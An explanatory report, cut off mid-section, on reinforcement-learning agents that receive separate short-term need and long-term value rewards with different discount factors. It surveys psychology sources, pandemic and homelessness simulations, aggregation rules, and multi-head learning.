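# Short-term needs and long-term values as separate reward signals in reinforcement-learning agents

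## What are needs, values and their reward signals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Usually the agent receives a single reward signal, a number after each action that is higher when things went better. A less common design gives it two. The first signal tracks needs, which are conditions such as food, rest or shelter that the agent has to keep satisfied and that become more urgent the longer they go unmet. The second tracks values, meaning what the agent considers important over the long run and how it ranks those things. The agent discounts delayed rewards at a separate rate for each signal, and it needs a rule for choosing an action based on both scores. Most of the difficulty is in designing that rule, though the signals are also more complicated than they look.

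### Rewards, returns and horizons

A *state* is the agent's situation, meaning where it is, what it has and what condition it is in. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and a *reward* is the number the agent receives afterwards. Learning means improving the agent's *policy*, the rule that takes a state and returns an action (or a probability for each action).

An agent that only chased the next reward would do badly, because many worthwhile actions pay late. So it tries to maximise a *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, each one shrunk according to its delay. The shrinking comes from the *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay. If the rewards after an action are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

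G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Discounting also has a technical purpose. When rewards have an upper limit and γ is below 1, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even if the task never ends, and a standard family of methods for computing good policies then reliably converges (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The agent cannot know the return in advance, so it uses an *expected return*, written Q(s, a), which is the average return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Textbooks call this the "action value", but this report uses "expected return" because "values" already means something else here.

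*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which changing only the discount factor γ changes the agent's choice. The agent stands at a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives a much larger reward later. The figures for the right branch fit a single reward of 200 that arrives four steps later, for a return of 200 × γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 that return is 5.12, so the agent goes left. The agent goes right at γ = 0.5, where the return is 12.5, and at γ = 0.9, where it is 131.22.

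In a second fork from the same paper, the left branch again gives a reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2 this return is 8 and the agent goes left; at 0.5 it is 12.5 and the agent goes right; at 0.9 it is 4.5 and the agent goes left again, because the final loss now counts almost in full. A high discount factor therefore gives more weight to late losses as well as late rewards, which matters for any action that brings a reward now and harm later.

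People often convert γ into an *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps the agent looks ahead. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses this horizon instead of γ to predict how training will go, because small changes in γ near 1 greatly change how far ahead the agent looks. For example, γ values of 0.97 and 0.99 give horizons of about 33 and 100 steps. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps after which no more than a chosen share of the total discount weight remains. The following figures are calculated from the two definitions.

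| γ | 1/(1−γ), in steps | Weight lying beyond that point | Steps until 5% or less remains | Present worth of a reward of 100 delayed by 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 29 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 299 | 90 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 still places about a third of its total weight on rewards beyond step ten. But the last column shows why two discount factors might be useful, because the same delayed reward is nearly worthless to one agent and keeps almost all its value for another.

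### Needs

The usual reference for needs is Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), which lists five sets: physiological needs such as hunger and thirst, then safety, love, esteem, and self-actualisation, the wish to become whatever one is capable of becoming. Maslow ordered them by what he called prepotency, meaning that a more basic need crowds out the others while it is badly unmet. He wrote that a starving man sees love, freedom and philosophy as useless because they do not fill the stomach, and sees utopia as simply a place with plenty of food.

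The other half of the theory is that a satisfied need stops motivating. Hunger doesn't motivate a well-fed person until something interrupts the supply of food. This is probably the most useful idea in the paper for designing a reward signal, because it means that the same meal has to earn a different reward depending on the agent's condition. Animals behave this way. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites experiments on rats that normally dislike intensely salty tastes. Once the rats are short of salt, they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in their new condition. *Urgency* is how strongly an unmet need motivates the agent at a given moment.

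Maslow's ranking is looser than its reputation. He guessed, with figures he admitted were arbitrary, that the average citizen has satisfied 85 per cent of his physiological needs, 70 per cent of his safety needs and so on down to 10 per cent for self-actualisation, with every level partly open at once. He also gave a list of exceptions. Some people become martyrs for an ideal. Another man gives up his job rather than lose his self-respect, starves for six months or so, and may then take the job back even at the price of that self-respect. (This last case is close to the whole problem in miniature: the pull of one motive stays put while the pull of the other grows until it wins.)

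Maslow offered his theory as a programme for research, and he himself complained of the lack of sound data. According to Illinois State University's page on him, the theory has been very influential but has very limited empirical support. A designer can borrow the idea of a pull that rises with deprivation without adopting the five-level ranking, because the two-signal design does not depend on the order of the levels, such as love coming before esteem.

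### Values

The standard definition of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines them as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or a group. A transsituational goal holds across situations, so security and independence are values, while thirst and a fondness for blue ties are not. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists also take values to be abstract goals that transcend situations.

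He sorted values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close by), tradition, conformity and security. To measure them, he asked people to rate 56 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The 1994 paper drew on 25,863 respondents in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and students.

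*Importance* in this sense is relative. Schwartz (2022), in a short summary of the theory, stresses that almost any action bears on several values at once and that the trade-off among them guides behaviour. People mostly become aware of their values when an action would serve one that they cherish and damage another. There is a consequence for the design that is easy to miss. If an agent receives one number for all its values together, somebody has already settled the trade-offs among those values before the question of needs comes up. The value signal is a compromise from the start. (So is the need signal, for an agent that is both hungry and cold.)

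The two lists also overlap in subject matter. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as mental representations of the motives people need to cope with three universal requirements, the first of which is the biological needs of the organism. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), which sets out 19 values, counts a survey item about being healthy and not sick under personal security. Achievement is both one of Schwartz's values and part of Maslow's need for esteem.

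Needs and values differ, at least in theory, in how their strength changes. A need grows stronger or weaker with the agent's condition, while a value stays roughly as important from one situation to the next, whether or not the agent has just acted on it. Motives can't be sorted into the two groups by topic, with health as a need and honesty as a value.

### Urgent or important, soon or late

The pairing of needs with urgency and values with importance comes from *Agent-based Modeling Meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025), a proposal for simulating homelessness policy in Barcelona. The paper also associates actions that respond to urgency with short-term reward and a low discount factor, and actions that respond to importance with long-term reward and a high discount factor.

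In symbols, the need signal has the discount factor γ_s and the value signal has γ_l. From the first the agent computes an expected return Q_s(s, a), from the second an expected return Q_l(s, a). Its policy is to take, in state s, the action a with the highest score on

⊕(Q_s(s, a), Q_l(s, a))

where ⊕ stands for the *aggregation rule*, whatever procedure combines the two numbers. Aguilera and colleagues leave ⊕ open.

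Their own case study shows one condition contributing to both signals. A sick person may have a need ("I am in pain") and a value ("I value being healthy"), and both point to getting medical attention. But the two pairings, urgent with soon and important with late, conflate the kind of claim something has on the agent with when its reward arrives. These often line up, as with a bed tonight and a steady job next year, but they don't have to.

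Some needs are long-term. A person with a chronic illness needs treatment for decades, even though skipping it today may do no noticeable harm for years. An agent with γ_s = 0.5 would almost ignore this need, because a harm of 100 ten steps away counts as only about 0.1 today. Maslow likewise listed savings accounts and insurance for old age, both long-term plans, among the expressions of the safety needs.

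People can act on some values immediately. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples of values that can matter at work or at school, with friends or with strangers. But a person who tells the truth in a conversation has acted on honesty in full as soon as they have spoken. Hedonism is an even clearer example, because in Schwartz's scheme it consists entirely of pleasure for oneself, which seldom involves a long wait.

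Of these two mismatches, the low γ_s does more damage. A high γ_l still counts immediate rewards at their full weight, so the refusal to lie registers in the value signal, but the sum of later rewards can outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, a benefit of 1 per step that never ends adds up to 100, so a lie that carries a penalty of 50 could come out ahead if it secured such a benefit. A low γ_s erases the late need almost completely, and no later step in the calculation can restore it. The mathematics does not require needs to have the short horizon; this is a modelling choice that is reasonable for hunger but bad for diabetes.

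### Three uses of the design

What counts as a good choice depends on what the agent is for, and discussions of needs and values tend to slide between purposes.

Aguilera and colleagues want to *simulate a person*, so that policymakers can see how people without homes might respond to a change in the law. A good simulation matches what people do, including their mistakes. If some hungry people steal, a simulation in which nobody ever steals is a bad one, even if the simulated behavior is admirable. The discount factors are then also empirical claims, and there is some reason to doubt them. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that discounting at one fixed rate does not fit the preferences researchers have measured in humans and animals.

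A system might instead *serve a person*, as an assistant or adviser, and have to infer that person's needs and values. Sotala's paper concerns "value learners", programs that would first learn what people value and then act on it, and argues that observed choices are a poor guide. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one experiment, three-year-olds pointed at a tray with five treats although they understood that they would receive the other tray, which held two. It would be wrong to conclude that they preferred fewer treats. A single ranking inferred from choices hides such conflicts, whereas two signals can represent them. The system should then be judged by whether the person ends up better off by their own standards, rather than by how well it predicts what they will do.

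The third possibility is *a machine with upkeep needs of its own*. A delivery robot has to recharge its battery, keep its motors cool and go in for repairs. It also has longer-term purposes, given by its designers, which act as its values. Its needs matter only because meeting them serves those purposes, as a robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything. If it drops an urgent medical delivery to top up a half-full battery, that is an engineering error, because charging doesn't benefit the robot the way food benefits a hungry animal.

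The same aggregation rule can therefore be right for a simulation, where a theft is only information about a policy, and wrong for an assistant that might recommend a real theft or a robot that might carry one out.

### A running example

One invented case, with invented numbers, is enough to compare the rules. A person in a large city has no home and has not registered with the local authorities. Aguilera and colleagues report that people in Barcelona cannot get primary healthcare without registering. It is late in the afternoon, the night will be cold, and the person has four options. Q_s is the expected return from needs and Q_l is the expected return from values, both already discounted.

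| Action | Q_s (needs) | Q_l (values) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a bed now | 10 | 2 |
| Attend a registration appointment | 1 | 9 |
| File the papers, then queue for a bed | 6 | 8 |
| Steal | 12 | −20 |

The bed meets this person's needs tonight but does little for their long-term values. The appointment mainly serves those values. Filing the papers and then queueing gets most of the benefit of registration and some chance of a bed. Theft meets tonight's needs best but seriously violates this person's values.

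No action in the table is at least as good as another in both columns, so comparing the returns doesn't eliminate any action, including theft. The choice depends on the aggregation rule, of which there are three main families. A *weighted sum* multiplies each expected return by a fixed weight and adds the results. A *lexicographic rule* ranks the signals and uses the second only to choose among the actions that are best on the first. A *constrained rule* maximises one signal while keeping the other above a set level.

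## Who proposed separating them, and what has been built?

Aguilera and colleagues presented their two-signal proposal at the IJCAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025. They gave the formula but left most of what goes into it for later work. Their earlier models had put needs and values into a single score, following a simulation of the coronavirus pandemic. The limitations of the agents in that simulation suggest why a second signal might help.

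### One score for everything

In March 2020 Frank Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, asked students and colleagues to help him simulate the coronavirus crisis. Their unfunded project, ASSOCC, simulated a small town whose residents work, shop, meet friends and infect one another. Dignum's book about the project, *Social Simulation for a Crisis* (2021), rejects goals and utility functions, two common ways of driving such agents' behaviour. A large goal makes behaviour rigid, and a small one disappears as soon as the agent reaches it. A utility function, meaning a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes, misses how preferences shift with circumstances. For example, people ordinarily have plenty of company and so barely notice that they need it, but in a long lockdown the need can become pressing.

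ASSOCC agents have twelve needs instead, among them food, sleep, health, belonging, autonomy and compliance with rules. Each need has a satisfaction level, normally between 0 and 1. For needs that arise within the agent, such as sleep and belonging, the level changes at every step:

satisfaction now = d × satisfaction one step earlier + gain from the last action

The gain is zero if the action did nothing for that need or if it failed, for example because a shop was closed. The decay factor d sets how fast the need returns. (The book writes it as γ, but it does not discount future rewards.) It is 0.8 for sleep, conformity and compliance, 0.95 for avoiding risk, and 0.99 for belonging, luxury, leisure and autonomy. One step is a quarter of a day. An agent that stays awake loses half its sleep satisfaction in about three steps, while one that sees nobody takes 69 steps, or just over 17 days,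 to lose half its sense of belonging. The level for food is instead the stock at home divided by a full reserve.

The agent lists its available actions, at most about five, and picks the one with the highest expected satisfaction across all its needs, giving extra weight to the physical ones. It usually goes to work, because that brings money, complies with the rules, supports autonomy and, if friends work there too, adds to belonging. An agent can also break a rule, which lowers its compliance, but after long isolation the gain in belonging may be larger.

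The model uses a country's cultural profile to derive how each agent ranks Schwartz's values, then uses that ranking to adjust the agent's needs. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) goes further and turns the values themselves into needs that run down over time. For example, the need for belonging represents part of universalism. This is a large simplification, because people don't usually care less about honesty after telling the truth.

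The single score did produce some interesting side effects in a simulation by Dignum and colleagues of a town of about 330 agents. Schools closed as soon as one person was infected, and a parent from each affected household worked from home. Over 40 runs, the closure did not lower the peak of infections. The two peaks they report are around 210 and 215 infected agents, a difference they call not significant, although a few lines later they treat the closure as having raised the peak. They attribute this to agents who had spent the week at home, were short of company by Saturday, and went shopping, where they mixed with people from outside their usual circle. This is plausible, and an epidemic model without needs would have missed it. But the team tuned the needs until ordinary days looked normal, so the result depends on their settings and isn't evidence about real families.

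These agents can't plan. They compare actions by how the next step will affect their needs. A need for financial stability gives them some reason to keep money in reserve, but the team left out longer-term achievements, such as getting an education, because it considered them unimportant for its purpose. That is reasonable in a model of lockdowns, but for a person without a home, the steps that matter most are often long-term.

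### From the pandemic to poverty

Montes, Curto and colleagues adapted the needs model in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) to study how discrimination against poor people affects poverty. Their agents have basic needs and social needs. For every possible action, an agent calculates how much the action would satisfy each need, weighted by the need's current urgency and the importance of its category. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) followed with a proof of concept. In it, the speed at which a need returns depends on the need and on the agent's status.

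The group's work therefore already included urgency and importance two years before the proposal, as two weights in one score. If the weights multiply, as the description suggests, an important matter that isn't urgent now scores close to zero. Suppose registering with the city has an importance of 10 and an urgency of 0.05, while a hot meal has an importance of 2 and an urgency of 0.9. For equal amounts of satisfaction, the meal scores 1.8 and registration scores 0.5. The meal will score higher again tomorrow, because the agent will be hungry again and registration will be no more urgent than before. One way to avoid this is to give importance its own return, with a longer horizon.

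That is an inference from the order of the papers. Aguilera and colleagues give a broader reason. They want richer motives than Maslow's hierarchy, the sole driver of choice in a comparable simulation of disaster recovery. But Aguilera's two-page outline of her doctoral project, *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* (2025), does describe the same sequence. It starts from Dignum's needs model and then improves on it with a decision process that has short-term and long-term rewards. The outline describes the new decision model as still under development.

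### What people can do and what they choose

The proposal's other ingredient is the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen originated and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. It judges a society by what people are able to do and be, not only by what they own. A bicycle, for example, is a resource. Whether it lets its owner get around depends on *conversion factors*, such as whether the person can ride, whether the law allows it and whether the road is under snow. The resulting ability is a *capability*, and actually riding is a *functioning*. Whether a person who is able to ride does so depends on *choice factors*, which are whatever leads someone to take one option over another.

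Aguilera and colleagues match each of these notions to a part of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem.

| Capability approach | Decision process | In the Barcelona case |
|---|---|---|
| Resources and personal characteristics | State | Health, registration, healthcare services |
| Conversion factors | Transition probabilities (how likely an action is to lead to each next state) | The rule that bars unregistered people from primary care |
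| Capabilities | Possible actions | Being able to see a doctor |
| Choice factors | Short-term and long-term rewards | "I am in pain"; "I value being healthy" |
| Functionings | Actions taken | Seeing the doctor, or going without |

The mapping helps distinguish a person whom the law keeps from seeing a doctor from one who stays away by choice, even though the two look the same in the records. The model represents the legal barrier in the transition probabilities, where an impossible action leaves the agent in the same state, and the reluctance in the rewards. A researcher can then change the law and the motives independently.

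Choice factors are the least defined part of the capability approach. The proposal quotes the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who wrote that very little can be said about them in general terms because they are so closely tied to a person's history. Aguilera and colleagues use needs and values to fill this gap. They considered Maslow's hierarchy unsuitable because the capability approach treats all ten of Nussbaum's central capabilities, from bodily health to play, as essential. In the preprint, they also ranked some capabilities, drawing on a World Bank study and on interviews by the charity Cáritas. They put bodily health on the same level as affiliation and control over one's environment, and put life itself on a secondary level with play. The published version omits this ranking.

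### The rule and what it leaves open

In the proposal, the agent's state includes its needs and value preferences as well as its health and resources. Because hunger can be part of the state, the agent can rank outcomes differently when it is hungry, which addresses Dignum's complaint about fixed rankings. Values can also change. In one of the group's examples, a careless cyclist cares more about staying healthy after an accident. But if an agent scores its actions by how well they satisfy its preferences, and its actions also change those preferences, it can do well by coming to want only what is easy to get, and nothing in the formula prevents this. For example, a simulated patient who can't register might "recover" by ceasing to care about healthcare.

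The policy always takes the action with the highest ⊕(Q_s, Q_l). Two agents in identical states therefore behave identically, and any variety in the population has to come from their profiles. The group plans to generate the profiles from anonymised surveys that non-profit organisations carry out each year.

The rule cannot be run yet because three parts of it are unspecified. Aguilera and colleagues do not define ⊕, and they say that the model's novelty would lie in defining it. They also give no values for the two discount factors. Finally, they describe the content of the two returns as a main object of their research, so Q_s and Q_l are not yet defined.

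They assume, at least provisionally, that values prevail over needs when the two conflict. Their example is a person who urgently wants shelter but avoids social services because of a value such as security. They also say that, depending on results, they may add a constraint under which the agent addresses needs as long as these do not conflict with values.

The two remarks sound alike but can lead to different actions. In the running example, if values always win, the person goes to the registration appointment, which has the highest Q_l (9). A rule that serves needs except where they conflict with values excludes the theft. It then picks the bed, which has a Q_s of 10, as long as the bed's low Q_l of 2 doesn't count as a conflict.

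### The patient who has to choose

The proposal's example involves two sick people, only one of whom is registered with the city. The registered patient can get medical attention, which always leads to better health and a reward of +10, or go without it, which always leads to worse health and a reward of −10. This patient gets medical attention. The unregistered patient can't get it, however much they want it, so they go without and receive −10.

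This case illustrates how a law can shape behaviour, but it doesn't test the separation of needs and values because it contains no need signal. "I am in pain" appears in the list of motives, but Aguilera and colleagues state that they leave out urgency-based actions, and the rewards reflect only how highly the patient values health. With only one signal, ⊕ has nothing to combine. The discount factor has no effect either, because each action in the case as described brings one immediate reward.

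Adding the missing signal would not help much. Seeing the doctor is better for both pain and the value of health, so any rule that favours improvement on both signals would choose it for the registered patient. The unregistered patient has only one option. Telling the rules apart would require an action that helps on one signal and hurts on the other, such as keeping a clinic appointment when that means losing a place in the queue for a shelter bed.

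### What the group built next

The group's next paper, *Barriers to Healthcare* (Aguilera, Curto and Osman, 2025), studies the same policy and does contain a running simulation, with public code. In Barcelona, anyone with a permanent address can register. People without one have to meet social services repeatedly before they can register, and until then they can get emergency care but not regular medical visits.

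The simulation places two equally sick agents on a 6×6 grid with social workers always close by. Only one of the agents is registered. A successful medical visit or meeting with a social worker earns +10. After two meetings, the unregistered agent becomes registered. Failing at either, or choosing not to try, earns −5 and worsens the agent's health. If health reaches its minimum, the agent goes to hospital and receives −100, and the episode ends. The agents learn over 300 episodes by Q-learning, which estimates the expected return for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step.

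Both agents learn to recover. The registered agent needs two medical visits, while the unregistered one needs seven actions and takes about 150 episodes to find them, with heavy losses along the way. At 30 euros a visit, the two recoveries cost 210 euros in total, compared with 120 euros without the registration rule. The paper presents this as a sign that the barrier raises public spending as well as harming health.

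The direction is believable, but the figure is odd. At 30 euros each, a bill of 210 euros means seven visits, two for the registered agent and five for the other. By the stated rules, the unregistered agent should need only two meetings and then two visits. It is unclear why it makes three more visits, which account for the whole difference of 90 euros. If these are requests that the clinic turned down, the total includes charges for care that nobody received.

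*Barriers to Healthcare* adds up an action's contributions to the various capabilities, gives the agent the total as a single reward, and discounts everything at 0.99. It does not implement the two-signal rule, so it has no Q_s, Q_l or ⊕. The −100 penalty for hospitalization indirectly creates something like urgency, because an agent one bad step away from it has more to lose by waiting than a healthier one. But a successful visit earns the same +10 however ill the agent is, whereas a need signal would give a larger reward for relief when the need is greater.

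The simulation also reverses the proposal's example of a person who acted on a value by staying away from social services. The agent gets a penalty of 5 every time it stays away, so staying away can only be a mistake. The group knows this is too simple. They name past trauma and a history of abuse as reasons people avoid services, and leave them for a later version of the reward.

How the group adds them will matter. One common technique for building extra motives into a reward, *potential-based shaping*, would not be enough. It gives each state s a score Φ(s), for instance a higher one the more the agent trusts social workers, and adds

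γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. Over a whole episode nearly all these additions cancel, because each state's score comes in once with a plus and once with a minus. In the standard form of the technique, what remains depends only on where the agent started. It is then the same for every strategy, so the best strategy with shaping is also the best one without it. Shaping of this kind can help an agent find out sooner that building trust pays off. It can't represent a person for whom staying away from social services matters more than getting registered, because that would take a motive strong enough to change which strategy is best.

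## How does an agent learn with two discount factors?

The agents in the Barcelona healthcare simulation learned from one reward with one discount factor. To add a second reward with its own discount factor, an agent only has to keep two estimates and update both after every step. But an expected return always depends on an assumption about what the agent will do later. The formula ⊕(Q_s, Q_l) doesn't specify that assumption, and the most obvious choice can produce an agent that never does anything.

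### Two estimates from one stream of experience

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a need reward r_s and a value reward r_l, and arrives in state s′. It then makes two updates:

Q_s(s, a) ← Q_s(s, a) + α [r_s + γ_s Q_s(s′, a′) − Q_s(s, a)]

Q_l(s, a) ← Q_l(s, a) + α [r_l + γ_l Q_l(s′, a′) − Q_l(s, a)]

The arrow means "replace with". The learning rate α (alpha) is a small number that sets how far one update moves the old estimate, and a′ is the agent's next action. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If both old estimates are 0, the step brings no reward, and both estimates for the next step are 8, then with α = 0.1, γ_s = 0.5 and γ_l = 0.9, Q_s rises to 0.4 and Q_l to 0.72.

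The agent can keep the estimates in two tables if the problem is small, but for a large problem it usually has a neural network whose first layers turn the observation into features, with a small output layer, or *head*, for each signal. Each record of experience (state, action, both rewards, next state) trains both heads, so the agent learns about its needs even while acting on its values. The discount factors aren't used to collect that record, and a designer can add a third horizon by adding a third head.

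An agent with several value heads may still have only one reward, though. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* estimates the value of a single reward at many discount factors. The agents in *When should agents explore?* (2021) have one head for the game's reward and one for a curiosity reward, both at γ = 0.997. Suppose stealing brings an immediate need reward of 12 and an immediate value reward of −20. An agent that combines them gets −8 whatever its discount factor, because discounting doesn't change an immediate reward. Only separate rewards preserve the conflict, and they do so even when their discount factors are equal.

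### An agent that waits forever

Standard Q-learning takes a′ to be the best next action according to the estimate it is updating. With one signal this is reasonable, because the agent intends to take that action. With two signals, Q_s estimates the return if every later action is chosen to meet short-term needs, and Q_l estimates the return if every later action is chosen to serve long-term values, but the agent can't choose its actions both ways.

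A small example shows the problem. The agent can go left for a reward of 1 on the need signal, or right for a reward of 1 on the value signal. Either move ends the task. The agent can also wait, which gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The discount factors are γ_s = 0.5 and γ_l = 0.9, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum Q_s + Q_l. The table gives that sum under three assumptions about what happens after the agent waits.

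| Action | Each signal controls its own future | Agent will go left | Agent will go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

If each signal's value is calculated as if that signal alone determined later actions, waiting gets the highest score, 1.4. This total adds 0.5 for going left next and 0.9 for going right next, but the agent can collect only one of these rewards. It faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits again.

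The agent can freeze even when the two rewards are unequal. If meeting the need gives a reward of 1 and acting on the values gives v, the agent waits whenever 0.5 + 0.9v exceeds both 1 and v, which is true for v between about 0.56 and 5. Raising γ_l to 0.99 widens the range to roughly 0.51 to 50. In this example, some range of rewards causes freezing whenever γ_s and γ_l add up to more than 1, as they do for most pairs a designer would want.

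*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same structure with a single discount factor and calls a state that traps the agent in this way an attractor. It compares the trapped agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but notes that the cause is different. A coin toss would save the donkey, whose options are tied, but a better way of breaking ties doesn't help the agent, because waiting scores higher than both alternatives.

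An agent can also get stuck walking into a wall. In another example, an agent stands among three fruits, each two moves away, and any move towards one takes it further from the other two. Moving towards a fruit scores γ + 2γ³, while walking into a wall, which leaves the agent in place, scores 3γ². At γ = 0.9, these scores are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

The fault could go unnoticed during training. Learning agents often explore by choosing some of their actions at random. If the agent in the left-or-right example picks one of its three actions at random a tenth of the time, it leaves by accident after 15 steps on average, and the problem becomes obvious only when somebody switches the exploration off.

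Laroche and colleagues prove that conflicting signals can't make the agent freeze if, for each signal, no action is worse than losing one turn. The example breaks this condition because going left destroys the reward on the right. Suppose instead that a person who takes a bed tonight can still register tomorrow. Going left then scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, going right first scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and waiting still scores 1.4. The agent takes the bed and then registers, which is roughly what we would want. Freezing is a risk when one choice rules out another, for example by giving up a place in a queue.

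### Estimating what the agent will really do

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward and its own learning process. Every subagent reports its expected return for each possible action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest total across subagents.

When each subagent reports a number for every action, instead of only recommending its favourite, the agent can find the action with the highest sum. In the running example, a needs subagent would recommend theft (12) and a values subagent would recommend the registration appointment (9). Neither would recommend filing the papers and then queueing for a bed, although that option has the highest sum, 14.

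Russell and Zimdars found that an agent that sums its subagents' scores behaves suboptimally if the subagents use Q-learning, but reaches the best overall policy if they use Sarsa. Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning in which a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, whichever signal favoured it. In the waiting example, an agent that will go left after waiting gives waiting a score of 0.5, and one that will go right gives it 0.9. Both scores are below 1, so the agent stops waiting.

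That guarantee doesn't carry over fully to two discount factors. Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result by adding up the signals' update equations and factoring out the common γ. With γ_s = 0.5 and γ_l = 0.9, there is no common γ to factor out, and the sum of the two returns is no longer the return on one combined reward. Each estimate can still be accurate for the behaviour the agent follows, but that behaviour may not be the best available, and the agent may make plans that it later abandons.

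The remedy also makes the estimates depend on the aggregation rule, ⊕. The value of filing papers today depends on whether the agent will go to the next appointment, which in turn depends on ⊕. The eight numbers in the running example therefore hold only for one assumed future, and a different rule could change them as well as the choice. An engineer who trains the estimates under a weighted sum and then switches to a lexicographic rule should retrain them.

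The proof by Laroche and colleagues also requires that every estimator receive the full state. An estimator whose input covers only hunger and cold can't predict that the agent will leave the shelter queue to meet a social worker.

One experiment compared three ways of estimating future reward in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions, where eating a fruit gives a reward of +1 and touching a ghost gives −10. Each fruit position had its own estimator. When each estimator's values were calculated as if it would control the agent's future actions, with γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this and gave near-optimal play, as did keeping γ at 0.9 and evaluating the agent's actual behaviour. The proof of convergence did not apply here because the estimators' inputs were limited to Pac-Boy's position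 and their own fruit, but learning converged anyway. In a third version, values were calculated as if future actions would be random, and the agent rarely ate all the fruit because it was too wary of ghosts.

Lowering the discount factor solved the problem in Pac-Boy with little loss of performance, because heading for the nearest fruit is nearly the best strategy in that game. It is a poor solution for an agent with long-term values, because the agent estimates those values separately only to give them a long horizon.

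### A working system from 2018

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built an agent with two rewards and two discount factors for Atari games in which points are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hardest game they studied in detail, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. They added a reward for novelty because an agent that learns only from points gets little feedback in such a game.

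The novelty reward comes from two neural networks. One has random settings that never change and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The reward is the prediction error, which is larger on unfamiliar screens than on familiar ones. Earlier curiosity bonuses often rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next, which could keep an agent watching random static on a television. Here the numbers to be predicted depend only on the current screen, so randomness in the game doesn't make them unpredictable.

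The agent has one head that estimates the game return and another that estimates the novelty return, and it adds the two estimates. In the main experiments, the discount factors were 0.999 for the game and 0.99 for novelty, which give horizons of about 1,000 and 100 steps. The game return stops at "game over", while the novelty return continues into the next game because there will still be new rooms to find. If the game return also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again.

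Both heads learn from the rewards that the agent's actual behaviour earns, as Russell and Zimdars recommended. The agent averaged 8,152 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a novelty reward and 4,753 for an average human. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

This comparison shows that a novelty reward helps, but not that separate heads do. A narrower test suggests that separate heads add little on their own. When both returns ended at "game over" and both discount factors were 0.99, a single head did slightly better than two. Burda and colleagues had expected the opposite. They kept the separate heads because they needed them to combine returns with different endings and horizons.

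The discount factors seemed to matter. Raising the one for the game reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the one for the novelty reward to 0.999 as well made it worse. This favors giving each signal its own horizon, but the comparison used five runs per setting and an early version of the code. When the team later repeated the best setting with ten runs, the results differed considerably. They think the scores depend heavily on chance choices, such as which way the agent leaves the first room.

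Like a need, the novelty reward has the shorter horizon and fades once satisfied, but it doesn't come back, as hunger does, when the agent goes without novelty.

The agent's main failure was on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has six doors and four single-use keys. To finish the level, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut, giving up an immediate reward, and save the keys for the last two doors. It rarely did this, even with a 1,000-step horizon. Burda and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of incentive to save keys, which left the agent to find the strategy only by rare accident. A high discount factor gives weight to a distant reward once the agent knows about it, but it doesn't help the agent discover the reward. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*: an agent can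 give weight to distant consequences and still fail to learn which earlier action caused them.

### One reward at many horizons

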